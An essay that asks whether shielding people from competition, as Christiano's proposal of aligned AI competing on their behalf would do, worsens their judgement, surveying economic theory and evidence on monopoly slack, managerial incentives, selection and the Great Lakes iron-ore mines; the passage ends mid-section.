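# Does protection from competition make decisions worse, and would it do so for people whose AI competes for them?

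## The question and the terms it needs

Competitive discipline is the pressure to decide well that comes from losing income, position or survival to a rival who decides better. Economists have long suspected that firms, managers and public offices grow careless without it. In a 2021 essay, "Decoupling deliberation from competition", the AI researcher Paul Christiano raised a similar suspicion about individuals in a future where AI systems compete on their behalf. These people would keep their money and safety however badly they thought. Whether they would think worse is an open question, and much of the relevant evidence comes from organisations that already have no serious rivals.

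### Letting AI do the competing

Christiano had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI and was at the Alignment Research Center when Filan (2021) interviewed him for a podcast. His proposal depends on a narrow sense of "aligned". In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* he calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants, and he compares it to a human assistant who tries their hardest for an employer. The assistant may misread the employer or get the facts wrong and still count as aligned. An AI aligned in this sense can also serve someone whose wants are petty or confused. Some researchers use the word in a much stronger sense, for AI whose effects turn out well.

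Christiano divides what people do into deliberation and competition. Deliberation covers thinking about what one wants, learning about the world, talking with other people, settling disagreements and finding better ways to do all of this. Competition covers making money, racing to build infrastructure, running political campaigns, advertising and fighting wars. At present the two are hard to separate. A woman who spends thirty years building a business, planning to decide afterwards what the money is for, will be a different person by then, partly because of the business. He feared that AI would speed competition up and make this worse. People would hand their decisions to whichever AI came first, because they would fall behind if they waited, and would adopt the ideas that spread best rather than those they would believe on reflection.

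Two rivals could agree to stop competing until each had worked out what they want. Christiano thought this would be very demanding, since they would have to stop fighting and also halt any economic development that might leave one of them ahead. His alternative, decoupling, lets competition continue without affecting how people work out what they want. Each rival has an aligned AI earn, bargain and defend for them. The AI gathers money and influence that can serve almost any purpose, and holds them until its owner knows how to use them. Eventually the owner's contribution to the competition would be so small compared with the AI's that the owner could drop out without being worse off. If the AI is also competent enough to keep its owner safe, the owner's conclusions will depend very little on the competition.

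An AI-buffered person is someone whose aligned AI handles earning, bargaining and defence, so that their own errors of judgement no longer reduce their resources. Christiano did not expect the separation to be clean. People learn from each other by talking and can manipulate each other the same way, so persuasion is part of both deliberation and competition, and he doubted that anyone could fully decouple it. Compromise is also hard to separate, because two people bargain differently once they know whose AI has won.

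### Alice, Bob and Charlie

Christiano thought that competition now keeps people's thinking sane to some degree, and he found it frightening that they could lose this check even where decoupling works as planned. He illustrated the point with three imaginary people.

Alice has decided that she does not care what happens with her resources, and she never wants to consider the question seriously. Ordinarily, people who care more about future influence would outcompete her and gradually gain what she owned. If an AI looks after her resources, she keeps them and perhaps gains more, and they eventually go to some purpose that nobody has thought about.

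People in Bob's community keep making mistakes about plain matters of fact and reach insane conclusions about what to do with their wealth. Communities with more accurate views would normally overtake them, because false beliefs lead to bad investments and bad harvests. But once AI systems do the investing and farming, the community's income depends on the AI's beliefs, so Bob's neighbours can go on being wrong without losing income.

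Charlie is careless, and over a long enough period he is bound to do something ruinous, such as building a misaligned AI or driving himself insane. Ordinarily, he would first suffer a series of smaller losses to more effective people, each leaving him with fewer resources to be careless with. Decoupling prevents the smaller losses but not the ruinous one.

In all three stories, competition leaves some people with a smaller share of the world but doesn't improve anyone's judgement. Alice does not start to care, and Bob's neighbours do not learn to reason. Economists call this a selection effect, in which average performance rises because weak organisations shrink or close. A treatment effect is the change that competition causes inside an organisation (or here a person) that keeps competing, as when a shopkeeper starts checking his stock properly because a rival has opened across the road.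 The harm decoupling would do depends on which effect matters more. If competition helps mainly through selection, AI-buffered people would judge about as well as people do today, but the bad judges among them would keep their wealth. If it helps mainly through treatment, people who now judge well would get worse at it.

Christiano described competition as neither a robust nor an optimal safeguard. He remained comfortable with decoupling on balance, though he said he had no settled view. He hoped people could agree on an arrangement that kept some of the discipline of competition without its drawbacks. Wei Dai, commenting on the essay, was much more pessimistic.

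### What it means to decide well

Decision quality is how well choices serve the decider's stated ends, given the information the decider had or could easily have got. It doesn't depend on how things turned out, and practical handbooks treat it the same way. *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (National Academies, 2026), a guide that draws on the experience of American transportation officials, lists four features of a good decision: the decider's beliefs fit the facts; the choice fits the decider's values; it comes at a workable time and in a form that the people affected will accept; and the decider is ready to revise it when facts or values change. Bob's community fails on the first of these. Alice's case is harder to judge, for reasons discussed below.

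Four other things are easy to mistake for decision quality, and much of the evidence on protected organisations concerns one of them.

The first is effort. A manager can work eighty hours a week on a product that a few days of market research would have shown was not worth pursuing. Effort also raises the question of whose ends count. Suppose a manager with no rivals avoids a quarrel over needless overtime because he likes a peaceful office. He serves his own ends fairly well and his employer's badly. When the decider is an organisation, its decisions should be judged by the ends it states, so in this case the firm has decided poorly even though the manager has not.

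Profit is an even worse guide. The only ferry company serving an island can run a foolish timetable and still earn more than a well-run company with three rivals, because the islanders have to pay its prices. Productivity, the amount produced for a given amount of labour and other inputs, at least leaves out prices. But a mill that inherits newer machines can produce more cloth per worker than a neighbouring mill whose manager makes better decisions about everything she controls.

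That leaves luck, which people find hard to ignore even when they mean to. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. If the higher figure applies to survivors, he can expect 0.92 × 15, or 13.8, more years with the operation and 10 without it. The students gave the physician's decision to operate an average rating of 0.85 when they read that the patient lived and −0.05 when they read that he died, though the odds and the physician's knowledge were the same in both versions. Across all the matched pairs of cases,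 success raised the rating by 0.70 points. The sample was tiny, but each student rated both versions, so differences between students cannot explain the gap. Many students also remembered and repeated their earlier answer, which would have made the gap smaller.

Outcomes are still sometimes fair evidence of how good a decision was. Baron and Hershey accept them when the judge does not know what the decider knew, and when a run of similar decisions lets people learn the true odds. Competition has to rely on the second condition, because a market rewards results regardless of the reasoning behind them. Over ten years of weekly pricing decisions, good and bad luck will roughly cancel, and the better pricer will probably do better. A person who decides only once what to do with a fortune has no such run of decisions, so competition would be a poor test of that decision even without any decoupling.

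### What researchers measure instead

A researcher can rarely see both what an organisation was aiming at and what it could have known, so studies use stand-ins.

Cost is the most common measure of decision quality. If two power stations produce the same electricity and one spends a fifth more on fuel and staff, that one probably has slack. Slack, which economists also call X-inefficiency, is the gap between what an organisation achieves and what it could achieve with the same resources. A cost comparison can't separate effort from judgement or show whether the output was worth producing. It also makes an organisation look more efficient than it is if it saves money by lowering quality in ways nobody records.

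Management scores come from interviews about how a firm tracks its work, sets targets and treats good and bad performers. The interviewer marks the answers against a scale. This gets closer to how people inside the firm make decisions. But the scores measure whether a firm follows practices that usually help, and a firm can monitor its work very well while pursuing the wrong target.

Forecast error, the gap between what a decision-maker expected and what happened, comes still closer to measuring judgement. *Strategic Inattention, Inflation Dynamics, and the Non-Neutrality of Money* (Afrouzi, 2024) used a survey of firms in New Zealand, which reported eight direct competitors on average. Firms with fewer competitors were more uncertain about prices in the economy as a whole, and earlier work by Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Kumar had found that such firms also tended to make larger forecast errors.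 Forecast error doesn't show whether the forecast mattered to the firm.

Bias is error that tends in one direction, such as habitually expecting projects to finish sooner than they do. Researchers like to measure it because it is hard to attribute to bad luck. But an unbiased forecaster can still make large errors in both directions, and a measured bias may do no harm to the person who has it.

Consistency can also serve as a proxy for decision quality, and measuring it doesn't require knowing the decider's aims. If someone's choices are consistent, there is some set of preferences that all of them serve. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) used consistency as a criterion of decision quality and measured it in a large experiment with Dutch households. Households whose consistency score was one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 percent more wealth. This is an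 association, though it held up when the researchers accounted for several other explanations. Consistency is a low bar in one respect, since Bob's neighbours could meet it while steadily pursuing an absurd project.

Deciding well may not be a single trait. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared people's supermarket purchases with their choices in experiments. How consistently people shopped had no correlation with how consistently they chose among risky options. Consistency scores on different experimental tasks correlated moderately with one another, and scores across shopping categories and periods correlated weakly to moderately. If deciding well consists of separate skills, protection could weaken one and not another, and a result about a utility's fuel bill is, by itself, weak evidence about how an heir chooses a purpose in life.

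### Kinds of shield

A shielded actor is a person or organisation whose income or survival depends little on how its decisions compare with its rivals'. Actors get this protection in several ways, two of which have well-known names.

The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the term "soft budget constraint" for an organisation that expects someone else to cover its losses. If a state steelworks runs out of money every spring and is given more each time, its budget doesn't limit its spending. Kornai developed the idea for socialist economies, but Kornai, Maskin and Roland (2003), in *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint*, note that it is also widely applied to market economies and compare it with other commitment problems. The rescuer would like to threaten to stop paying, but once the steelworks is built and the workers hired, paying again looks better than closing it, and the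 managers know this in advance.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman wrote that dissatisfied customers can go elsewhere, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. His "lazy monopoly" is an organisation that hardly suffers when customers leave, and may even welcome it, because the first to go are the demanding ones who would have complained the loudest. A subsidised railway, for example, faces fewer complaints when its fussiest freight customers switch to lorries. A little competition can therefore be worse than none, because customers who cannot leave may keep up the pressure by complaining. *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) presents a model in which voice is more likely in concentrated markets, where a firm has more to gain from keeping its customers content, and tests it on tweets to major American airlines.

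| Protection from | How it works | Example | Does an AI-buffered person have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Nobody else offers the same thing | A city's only water company | In effect: rivals exist, but the AI deals with them |
| Takeover | Nobody can buy the organisation and replace its managers | A company whose founder holds most of the votes | Yes, while the AI's defence holds |
| Bankruptcy | Someone else covers the losses | A state steelworks with a soft budget constraint | Yes: the AI's earnings do this |
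| Customers leaving | Departures cost the organisation little | A subsidised railway, Hirschman's lazy monopoly | Yes: the person need not sell anything |
| Consequences of error | Mistakes do not reduce what the actor owns | The beneficiary of a well-run trust | Yes, as far as resources go |

Hardly any real organisation has all five. A water company with no rivals can still go bankrupt or have to answer to a regulator, and a founder whom no shareholder can remove still needs customers. The AI-buffered person has all five, so this case is more extreme than any economists have studied.

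The last row needs a qualification, because even if an AI can stop a person's mistakes from making them poorer, those mistakes can still spoil what the person cares about. Without any rival being involved, someone loses a great deal if they spend a protected fortune on a project they would have hated had they understood it.

### A monopolist that buys less information

If a company has no rivals and its customers will pay almost any price, misjudging inflation costs it little. It might therefore buy a cheap inflation forecast, even though it could buy an excellent one, and often be wrong. A researcher who uses forecast error to measure decision quality would rate the company as a poor decision-maker.

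Afrouzi's model suggests caution about treating a firm's ignorance of inflation as a sign of bad decisions, because in the model such a firm is attending to what matters for its profits. The profit a firm loses is proportional to the square of the gap between its price and the ideal price, which depends partly on the wider economy and partly on what competitors charge. Firms have limited attention. When a firm has only two or three competitors, their individual mistakes move the average price it faces, so it benefits from watching them, even if that means watching the economy less. With many competitors, the mistakes largely cancel out. In the full version of the model, firms with more competitors also acquire more information overall, because a wrong price loses them more customers.

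A small calculation makes the logic plainer. Let a firm's loss from error be *b* times the variance of its forecast (the average squared error), let the variance start at σ², and let each unit of information cost *c*. On the measure of information that Afrouzi uses, buying κ units cuts the variance to σ²e^(−2κ). The firm wants to make the total of its losses and its information bill as small as possible:

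bσ²e^(−2κ) + cκ

It does best to buy information until the remaining variance is *c*/2*b*. Suppose that a competitive firm and a monopolist each start with a typical error of 4 percentage points (a variance of 16), and that information costs $8,000 a unit. Error costs the competitive firm $4,000 per squared point and the monopolist $1,000. The competitive firm spends about $11,100 on information and cuts its typical error to 1 point. The monopolist spends about $5,500 and stops at 2 points. Although the monopolist's typical error is twice as large, each firm loses $4,000 to its remaining errors. Cutting its typical error to 1 point would cost the monopolist about another $5,500 and save it only $3,000.

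The monopolist has therefore decided well by its own ends. This is the usual view in economics, where, according to Choi and colleagues, analysts explain differences between people's choices by differences in preferences, information, beliefs or constraints. But almost any blunder can pass as sensible on this view if we can suppose afterwards that the decider did not much mind. The definition limits this excuse in two ways. Only ends that the decider states count, and a decider that ignores information it could have got cheaply has decided badly. For example, a company decides badly if a good forecast is free on the central bank's website and nobody in the company looks at it. We can also test the excuse by seeing what happens when circumstances change, since a monopolist that is economising on information will buy more when information gets cheaper or errors get more expensive.

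It is also not obvious that protected firms have less use for information. Ahmed and Shopp (2023), in *How Does Competition Affect Incentives for Market Research?*, modelled two firms that can pay to learn about demand for their products. A firm that knows demand is high can charge more, but fierce competition pushes prices towards cost whatever the firm knows, so the knowledge is worth most to a monopolist. Better information also helps each firm keep its price in line with the other's, and this benefit peaks at a middling level of competition. When research is expensive, the first effect dominates, and firms do less of it the more they compete. When research is cheap, they do most of it at a middling level of competition. In an earlier model, Hwang (1995), in *Information Acquisition and Relative Efficiency of Competitive, Oligopoly and Monopoly Markets*, also found that monopolists acquire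 more information than competitive firms, and sometimes more than is efficient. These theoretical results are about a firm's own demand, and Afrouzi's survey is about inflation, so they do not contradict each other. But they do mean that it matters what a protected firm is ignorant of. If it knows little about its own customers, the excuse that the knowledge was not worth buying is much weaker.

The same excuse applies to some of what an AI-buffered person might neglect. If she stops following interest rates because her AI follows them, she has saved herself some trouble and lost nothing. The excuse does not apply to Bob or Charlie. For the monopolist, a small penalty meant that little it cared about was at stake. Bob's community no longer faces the penalty but has as much at stake as ever, since its members care what happens to their wealth and are about to waste it by acting on beliefs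 they could have checked.

Alice is a difficult case for this definition. She says she does not care what happens with her resources, so by her stated ends no use of them is a bad decision. The definition works for choosing how to reach a given aim, but not for choosing the aim itself. One could accept this result and say that Alice decides perfectly well. Or one could ask whether she would still be indifferent after learning what the resources could do and hearing the case for caring. That question is closer to what Christiano means by deliberation, and one cannot answer it with a cost comparison or by measuring forecast error.

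## Four ways competition could improve decisions

A monopolist keeps every dollar it saves. If the only cement maker in a region cuts its fuel bill by $1 million, its owners are $1 million richer, just as they would be if it had five rivals. So it isn't obvious why a lack of rivals would make a firm careless.

The economist John Hicks suggested in 1935 that comfort is one of the rewards of monopoly: "The best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life." He noted that profit often changes little near its highest point, so finding the exact optimum may not be worth the trouble. Suppose a firm can make a product for $20 a unit and sell Q units at a price of 100 − Q dollars. It does best to sell 40, for a profit of $1,600. If its manager guesses and sells 36, the profit is $1,584, so an error of 10 percent reduces profit by 1 percent. Guessing is riskier for a firm with close rivals, because its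 customers go elsewhere if its price is slightly too high. Hicks also thought it likely that monopolists would often be people who dislike extra effort.

This explains careless pricing better than it explains waste. A firm that burns $1 million of unnecessary fuel loses the full $1 million, even if small pricing errors would barely reduce its profits. Alchian and Kessel (1962), in *Competition, Monopoly, and the Pursuit of Money*, quote Hicks's remark and point out that it does not follow from his theory. If a monopoly is badly run, someone who could run it better should buy it, so competition for ownership should discourage waste in monopolies as competition for customers does in other firms. They make an exception for monopolies that nobody can sell, such as Bing Crosby's voice.

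Their own answer was that many monopolists do not really keep what they save. The state protects them only while their profits look moderate. Once a firm earns as much as it can without looking too profitable, cutting costs further brings its owners nothing, so its managers may as well have lavish offices, short hours and agreeable colleagues.

### Waste, or leisure that nobody counts

Leibenstein (1966), in *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"*, argued that economists had been measuring the wrong loss from monopoly. The textbook loss comes from customers who would have paid what a product costs to make but will not pay the monopoly price. This loss is small even on extreme assumptions. If half of national output comes from monopolies whose prices are 20 percent too high, and each 1 percent increase in price reduces sales by 1.5 percent, the loss is ½ × 20% × 30% over half the economy,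 or 1.5 percent of national income. Estimates at the time put monopoly prices only about 8 percent too high, which cuts the loss to about a quarter of 1 percent. Slack, which makes costs higher than they need to be, can easily waste as much. If a third of industries are monopolies and their costs are just 0.3 percent too high, the waste is already 0.1 percent of income.

Leibenstein thought the real figure was far larger. Advisers from the International Labour Organization had reorganised factories in several countries with little or no new equipment, mostly by changing the layout, the flow of materials or how workers were paid. The labour needed for each unit fell by 50 percent in a Burmese chair workshop and by 43 percent in an Israeli refrigerator plant. These results are good evidence that factories can produce far less than their equipment allows. They are poor evidence about monopoly,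 because Leibenstein did not compare firms that had rivals with firms that had none, and he acknowledged that nobody had shown the factories to be typical.

George Stigler attacked the idea of X-efficiency in 1976. On this view, slack is leisure, or some other goal, that nobody has measured. For example, a weaver who slows down makes less cloth but has a pleasanter day, and an observer who counts only the cloth will call the difference waste. According to the summary in Leibenstein (1978), *X-Inefficiency Xists*, Stigler regarded X-efficiency as an illusion and attributed the supposed cases partly to ignorance. Perelman (2011), in *Retrospectives*, explains that the dispute was heated because it concerned a basic assumption of economics, that firms minimise their costs.

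Stigler was right that someone often enjoys the slack. *Mining Surplus* (Greenwood and Weiss, 2013) describes how owners and unions in the North American iron-ore industry divided the surplus before Brazilian mines became serious competitors. But the firm still falls short of its stated ends, and the arrangement may not suit the manager very well. Alchian and Kessel, who had described slack as efficient pursuit of non-monetary rewards, noted that people get less satisfaction from a dollar they can spend only in certain ways. A manager would probably prefer $500 in cash to a $1,000 office carpet, and the owner would rather pay the $500. Where no regulator prevents that bargain, something else must. Later economists mostly looked for the explanation in what owners cannot observe.

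### Motive

An owner usually cannot tell whether a manager has looked hard for savings, because high costs may come from laziness or bad luck. The owner therefore has to pay by results. But a manager who dislikes risk will want extra pay if his income depends partly on luck, so tying his pay closely to profits is expensive. As a result, he may keep only a small part of what he saves the firm.

Suppose a cost cut is worth 5 to the owner. The manager dislikes the extra work it would take as much as losing 3, and his bonus for it would be only 0.5, so he doesn't make the cut. Then a rival opens, and skipping the cut would now make the firm 20 percentage points more likely to close. The manager values his job at 20, so avoiding that risk is worth 0.2 × 20, or 4, to him. Including the bonus, he would gain 4.5 from making the cut, which is more than 3, so he makes it even though the owner hasn't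 changed his contract.

Schmidt (1997), in *Managerial Incentives and Product Market Competition*, modelled this fear of liquidation together with an opposing effect: rivals also take sales, which makes cutting costs less valuable to the firm. If the firm shrinks until the same cut is worth only 2, no owner would pay a bonus of 3 for it. If the manager's job is safe either way, nobody makes the saving. If his job depends on it, he may put in effort worth 3 to save only 2 in costs. Schmidt found some natural conditions in which more competition always reduces slack, but in general the result could go either way. In one simple example, effort may rise as the first rivals join a monopolist and will eventually fall as competition intensifies.

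Managers and owners may also cut costs to win their rivals' customers. A bakery that saves 10 cents a loaf on 1,000 loaves a day gains $100 a day. If it has a competitor next door, it can also use part of the saving to lower its price and win some of that competitor's customers, so it has an extra reason to cut costs. Economists call this business stealing. But sharing a market can also weaken the incentive to cut costs, because two bakeries in a town each bake less than one would alone, and saving 10 cents a loaf on 400 loaves gains only $40 a day.

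Raith (2003), in *Competition, Risk, and Managerial Incentives*, worked out which effect is stronger when firms can freely enter and leave the industry. If customers start to treat the firms' products as close substitutes, prices fall and some firms leave. The survivors have more to gain from undercutting each other, so owners give their managers stronger incentives to reduce costs. But if entry becomes cheaper, incentives weaken. Both changes would ordinarily count as "more competition", so a study that only counts firms could find either result.

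The answer also depends on how customers behave. In the main version of the model in Etro (2026), *Moral Hazard and Competitive Paradoxes*, a larger market attracts more firms but doesn't change managers' effort, whereas in Raith's model it strengthens incentives. Etro also found conditions in which firms face fewer competitors and managers work harder when owners see managers' effort less clearly. Poor information makes managers expensive to motivate, so fewer firms enter, and each one sells so much that a small saving per unit becomes worth paying for.

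### Comparison

Rivals can also help an owner judge a manager. If a shipping line loses money in a year when every other line makes a profit, its owners won't believe that the weather was to blame. Bengt Holmström developed this idea in 1982. Summarising this line of work in *Why is Productivity Correlated with Competition?*, Backus (2019) says that when the same luck affects several managers, each additional manager's results help separate effort from luck, and that with enough managers, owners could get the best possible effort.

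A small model in Farrell (2001), *Monopoly Slack and Competitive Rigor*, can be used to calculate how much this help is worth. A firm can choose between two production methods. Each has an even chance of being cheap, and nobody knows in advance whether either is. The manager can pick one without testing, or make the effort to test one and switch to the other if the first turns out to be expensive. Testing raises the chance of ending up with a cheap method from ½ to ¾. The owner sees only the final cost.

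Suppose the manager would accept pay of 1 for a job without testing but would want 1.65 to test, because testing is unpleasant. An owner who could watch him would pay 1.65, but one who cannot must tie his pay to the outcome, at about 2.72 for low costs and 0.37 for high costs. Because he dislikes this gamble, his pay has to average about 2.13. Now add a rival firm that faces the same two methods and whose manager does test. If both managers test, they will both find any low-cost method, so the first manager can never have high costs while the rival has low ones. The owner can therefore get him to test for 1.65 by threatening a severe penalty for falling behind the rival, since he will never suffer it if he tests.

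If each method has only a 1 in 10 chance of being cheap, and testing is twice as unpleasant, a lone firm has to pay its manager more than 4,000 on average to make him test, while a firm with a rival pays 2.72. No sensible monopolist would pay that much, so its owners will let the manager guess, and they will often end up with an expensive method when a cheap one was available. This explains the puzzle without assuming that anyone is irrational or indifferent to money. Saving a dollar is worth as much to the monopolist as to anyone else, but the monopolist has to pay its manager more to look for the saving.

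Farrell's comparison works perfectly because both managers are searching among the same methods and do not agree to be lazy together. Ivars (2026), in *Designing Managerial Incentives in Competitive Markets*, uses a more general model to separate the information a rival's results provide from the rival's effect on profits. Suppose a manager succeeds 60 percent of the time if he works and 30 percent if he does not, and he will work only if doing so raises his expected pay by at least 1. An owner who pays only for success must pay 2 on average to make him work. If shared conditions raise the chance that both firms succeed by 6 percentage points, and the chance that both fail by the same amount, the owner can pay only when this manager succeeds and the rival's fails, which lowers the average payment to 1.5. If the firms' luck is unrelated, using the rival's results does not lower the payment.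 And if competition has reduced the revenue from a success so much that the manager's work brings in less than 1.5, the owner will not pay for it, even with the information from the rival's results.

Competition can limit a manager's waste through prices, even when no owner looks at a rival's accounts. In the model in Hart (1983), *The Market Mechanism as an Incentive Scheme*, some firms maximise profit, others have managers with their own aims, and some cost changes affect all of them. For example, a manager who must deliver $2 profit on each unit might sell at $12 with costs of $10. If only his costs fall to $8, he can spend $2 a unit on idle staff and still deliver the profit. If costs fall everywhere, the profit-maximising firms expand and the price drops, say to $10. He must then keep his costs at $8 to make his $2, which leaves nothing for idle staff.

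Hart assumed that managers want enough pay to get by and care little for more. Scharfstein (1988), in *Product-Market Competition and Managerial Slack*, changed this assumption and found that competition may increase slack. If a plausible change in managers' preferences can reverse the result, the general claim that competition reduces slack depends on facts about managers that neither model establishes. Scharfstein concluded that economists did not yet understand precisely how competition affects incentives.

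Comparison with rivals is also limited, because it shows a firm only what its rivals have managed to do. In Leibenstein's model, each firm's costs respond to what it expects the industry's average to be. Suppose, for simplicity, that every firm lets its costs settle at $4 plus half of last year's industry average. Starting from $12, the average falls to $10, then to $9 and $8.50, and eventually levels off at $8. It stays there even if the best available methods would cost $6, because no firm does well enough to push the others to improve.

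### Feedback

Losing customers can show a manager that he is wrong, even if he is hard-working and well supervised. When a hotel raises its prices and its guests move across the street, the owner learns something he would not have learned if his were the only hotel in town. He may then copy his competitor. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) describes imitation as the main way firms cope with not knowing what works. Firms copy what successful businesses have in common, often without knowing why it helps, and careless imitators sometimes discover an improvement by accident.

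A firm that looks only at its own results will struggle to detect a modest mistake. Suppose a bad rule costs 2 percentage points of growth a year, and luck typically moves growth by 10 points in either direction. A firm that drops the rule needs about 100 years of results before the improvement is twice the likely error in its average growth. Suppose instead that an industry has 100 firms, half of which follow the rule, and that each firm's luck is independent. Comparing the two halves gives an equally clear answer in four years. If competitors are removed, the remaining firms can still get this evidence as long as they can observe others doing similar work, but they have one less reason to look for it.

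Leibenstein gathered several cases in which firms did not look for ways to improve, or looked and did nothing. Two Egyptian oil refineries stood less than half a mile apart, and for many years workers in one produced nearly twice as much as workers in the other. The less productive refinery began to improve only after its management was entirely replaced. The president of an American corporation reported hiring engineering consultants after spending had missed its forecast by 30 percent, though the company could presumably have used their advice earlier. Leibenstein thought that people generally know many things only vaguely, and find out the details when they have a strong enough reason. If he was right, the feedback people get depends partly on how motivated they are to seek it.

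Learning from experience also needs conditions that business often lacks, two of which Alchian named. First, people must be able to tell whether a trial has succeeded, which means comparing it with what else they could have done. Second, they must be able to reach the best position through a series of small improvements, without having to do worse along the way. He compared the learner to a nearsighted grasshopper on a heap of rocks, which can climb to the top of its own rock but may have to go down first to reach the top of the heap. If circumstances keep changing, even the first condition fails, because this year's result no longer shows whether last year's method was better.

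Where feedback does work, it teaches people about whatever they are competing for. A newspaper owner who wants a well-informed public will learn from falling sales that readers prefer the other paper, but not whether they are better informed.

### Selection

Average decisions can improve even if nobody is motivated, supervised or taught. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Eventually, only the travellers on that road are still moving. An observer might credit them with foresight, but they were lucky. If someone moves the petrol stations to another road, the pattern of traffic changes even though no traveller has changed route.

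The same can happen among firms. Suppose wages rise and every businessman tells an interviewer that he has not changed the size of his workforce. Firms that happened to employ fewer people per machine now have lower costs and are more likely to survive, so the industry as a whole shifts towards using less labour. Alchian used this extreme case to show that the result does not require purposeful behaviour, though he did not believe that real firms behave blindly.

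Selection is slow when mistakes are small. If a rule shrinks its users by 2 percent a year relative to everyone else, their relative size halves in about 35 years. If users and non-users begin with equal shares of an industry, the users would have one-third of it after 35 years and one-fifth after 70. At 0.2 percent a year, halving their relative size would take about 350 years. Bankruptcy can speed this up, but only for mistakes large enough to cause it.

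Luck also interferes with selection. Alchian borrowed an illustration from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years of eight-hour days, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. An old firm may likewise have survived by luck. Success is also relative, so a firm can succeed by doing better than its rivals even if they all perform poorly. And selection cannot favour a good rule that nobody has tried.

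Selection also favours whatever makes firms grow, regardless of what their owners are trying to achieve or how carefully they chose those aims. Christiano's indifferent Alice would lose ground, but so would a careful person who had concluded that the best use of her money was to give it away now, because both have lower growth.

Selection may matter less in practice than it does in Alchian's thought experiments. Backus studied American concrete plants to test whether competition raises productivity by driving out weaker plants (selection) or by making individual plants improve (treatment), and found that plants themselves became more productive where competition was stronger.

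### If competition stopped

The models generally compare markets with more and less competition. They do not show what happens to a firm or a person in the years after rivals disappear. The predictions in the table below are therefore inferences from how each mechanism works, and none of the economists above proved them.

Effort should respond fastest to protection, because a manager can stop trying as soon as he feels safe. Leibenstein reports that when members of the factory advisers' missions returned to certain plants in India and Pakistan after a year or more, the managers had gone back to the old methods. They had seen the better methods working, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation. This evidence is indirect, because nothing about the managers' competition is known to have changed. The benefit of comparison should last as long as the old benchmarks remain useful. An owner who knows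 what rivals spent on fuel last year can still use the figure this year, but not after everyone has changed furnaces.

After competition ends, skill should last longer than effort. People who learned to judge a market by losing money in it keep some of that ability, but their successors would have to learn it another way. The effects of selection fade most slowly. When selection stops, every rule and aim still has the share of resources it had before. New mistakes then accumulate because the people who make them no longer lose resources as a result. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that this is already happening to whole cultures.

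| Mechanism | How fast decisions would get worse | What would happen if competition returned | What would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Within months or a few years | Effort would recover about as quickly, unless skills had faded in the meantime | Effort, including the effort of looking for information |
| Comparison | Slowly while old benchmarks still apply, then faster as methods and conditions change | Owners could judge managers again once they had rivals' results | Managers' effort, and owners' knowledge of what is achievable |
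| Feedback | Over years or a generation, as conditions change and experienced people leave | Partial recovery, since people would have to make and notice mistakes again | Skill and beliefs about what works |
| Selection | Over decades or centuries when mistakes are small, sooner when they are ruinous | Recovery would be about as slow | Which rules and aims command the most resources, even if no individual changes |

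## Firms without rivals and managers safe from takeover

For nearly a century, the steel mills along the lower Great Lakes bought their iron ore from mines in Minnesota and a few other places nearby. Because ore is heavy and cheap, foreign mines could not afford to ship it so far inland. In the early 1980s, Brazilian producers began offering ore in Chicago for less than the local price. Schmitz (2005), in *What Determines Productivity?*, used the industry's production records, some for individual mines, to work out how the local producers responded to this sudden competition.

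### How the mines lost their protection

A Brazilian mine could sell its ore in Europe or in Chicago. Chicago was worth the trouble only if the price there exceeded the European price by more than the extra cost of shipping. Schmitz illustrates this with figures from 1994, when Brazilian pellets (small balls of processed ore) cost $38.03 a ton delivered to Europe. Shipping a ton cost $6.50 to Europe and $24.35 to Chicago. At those prices, local mines could have charged up to

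38.03 + (24.35 − 6.50) = $55.88

before Brazil had any reason to ship to Chicago. That ceiling is 47 percent above the European price.

The same calculation explains how the mines could lose their protection even if shipping to Chicago did not get cheaper. When steel production collapsed in Europe and on the American coasts, the price Brazil received at its own docks for ore bound for Europe fell by more than 25 percent between 1982 and 1984. On the 1994 figures, a fall of that size would lower the ceiling by about $8. Brazilian pellets would have cost over 20 percent more than local ones in Chicago in 1978, but over 20 percent less by the early 1980s.

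The local mines had always been near each other, and Minnesota alone had eight pellet mines in 1980, but there was less competition than the number of firms would suggest. They all dealt with the same union, the United Steelworkers, and paid heavy taxes to the towns around them. When Inland Steel opened a new mine in the late 1970s, it signed essentially the same union contract as the others.

Minnesota's pellet output fell by about half between 1980 and 1982, and owners temporarily closed every mine while they considered shutting it for good. Output per hour of labour at the state's mines had barely improved in the decade before 1980, but by 1987 it had more than doubled. Canadian mines also doubled their output per hour of labour, and they got nearly 60 percent more ore from each unit of fuel and other materials.

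Some of this could have come from the weakest mines closing. Schmitz separated that effect from changes inside the mines and also considered other ordinary explanations.

| Possible explanation | What Schmitz found |
|---|---|
| Weak mines closed | Closures never accounted for more than 7 percent of Minnesota's gain |
| Mines shrank and dug only their best deposits | Most surviving mines produced at least as much in the late 1980s as in 1980 |
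| Technology improved | There was no major advance, and investment was at a record low relative to output |
| Workers became more skilled | Canadian hours fell by 46 percent from 1981 to 1990, and by 43 percent after adjusting for workers' age and education, so average skill rose only slightly |
| Mines replaced expensive labour with electrical power | Canadian wages did not rise relative to the price of electricity |

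Improvement inside mines that stayed open accounted for at least 73 percent of Minnesota's gain, and for over 90 percent from 1990 onwards.

### Rules that kept machines idle

Before the crisis, union contracts strictly separated operating machines from repairing them. A truck driver could not replace a wiper blade, tighten a bolt or help the mechanic who came to do it. Some mines also divided repair work into nearly 30 job classes, so a welder might have to wait for a pipefitter to do something the welder could easily have done.

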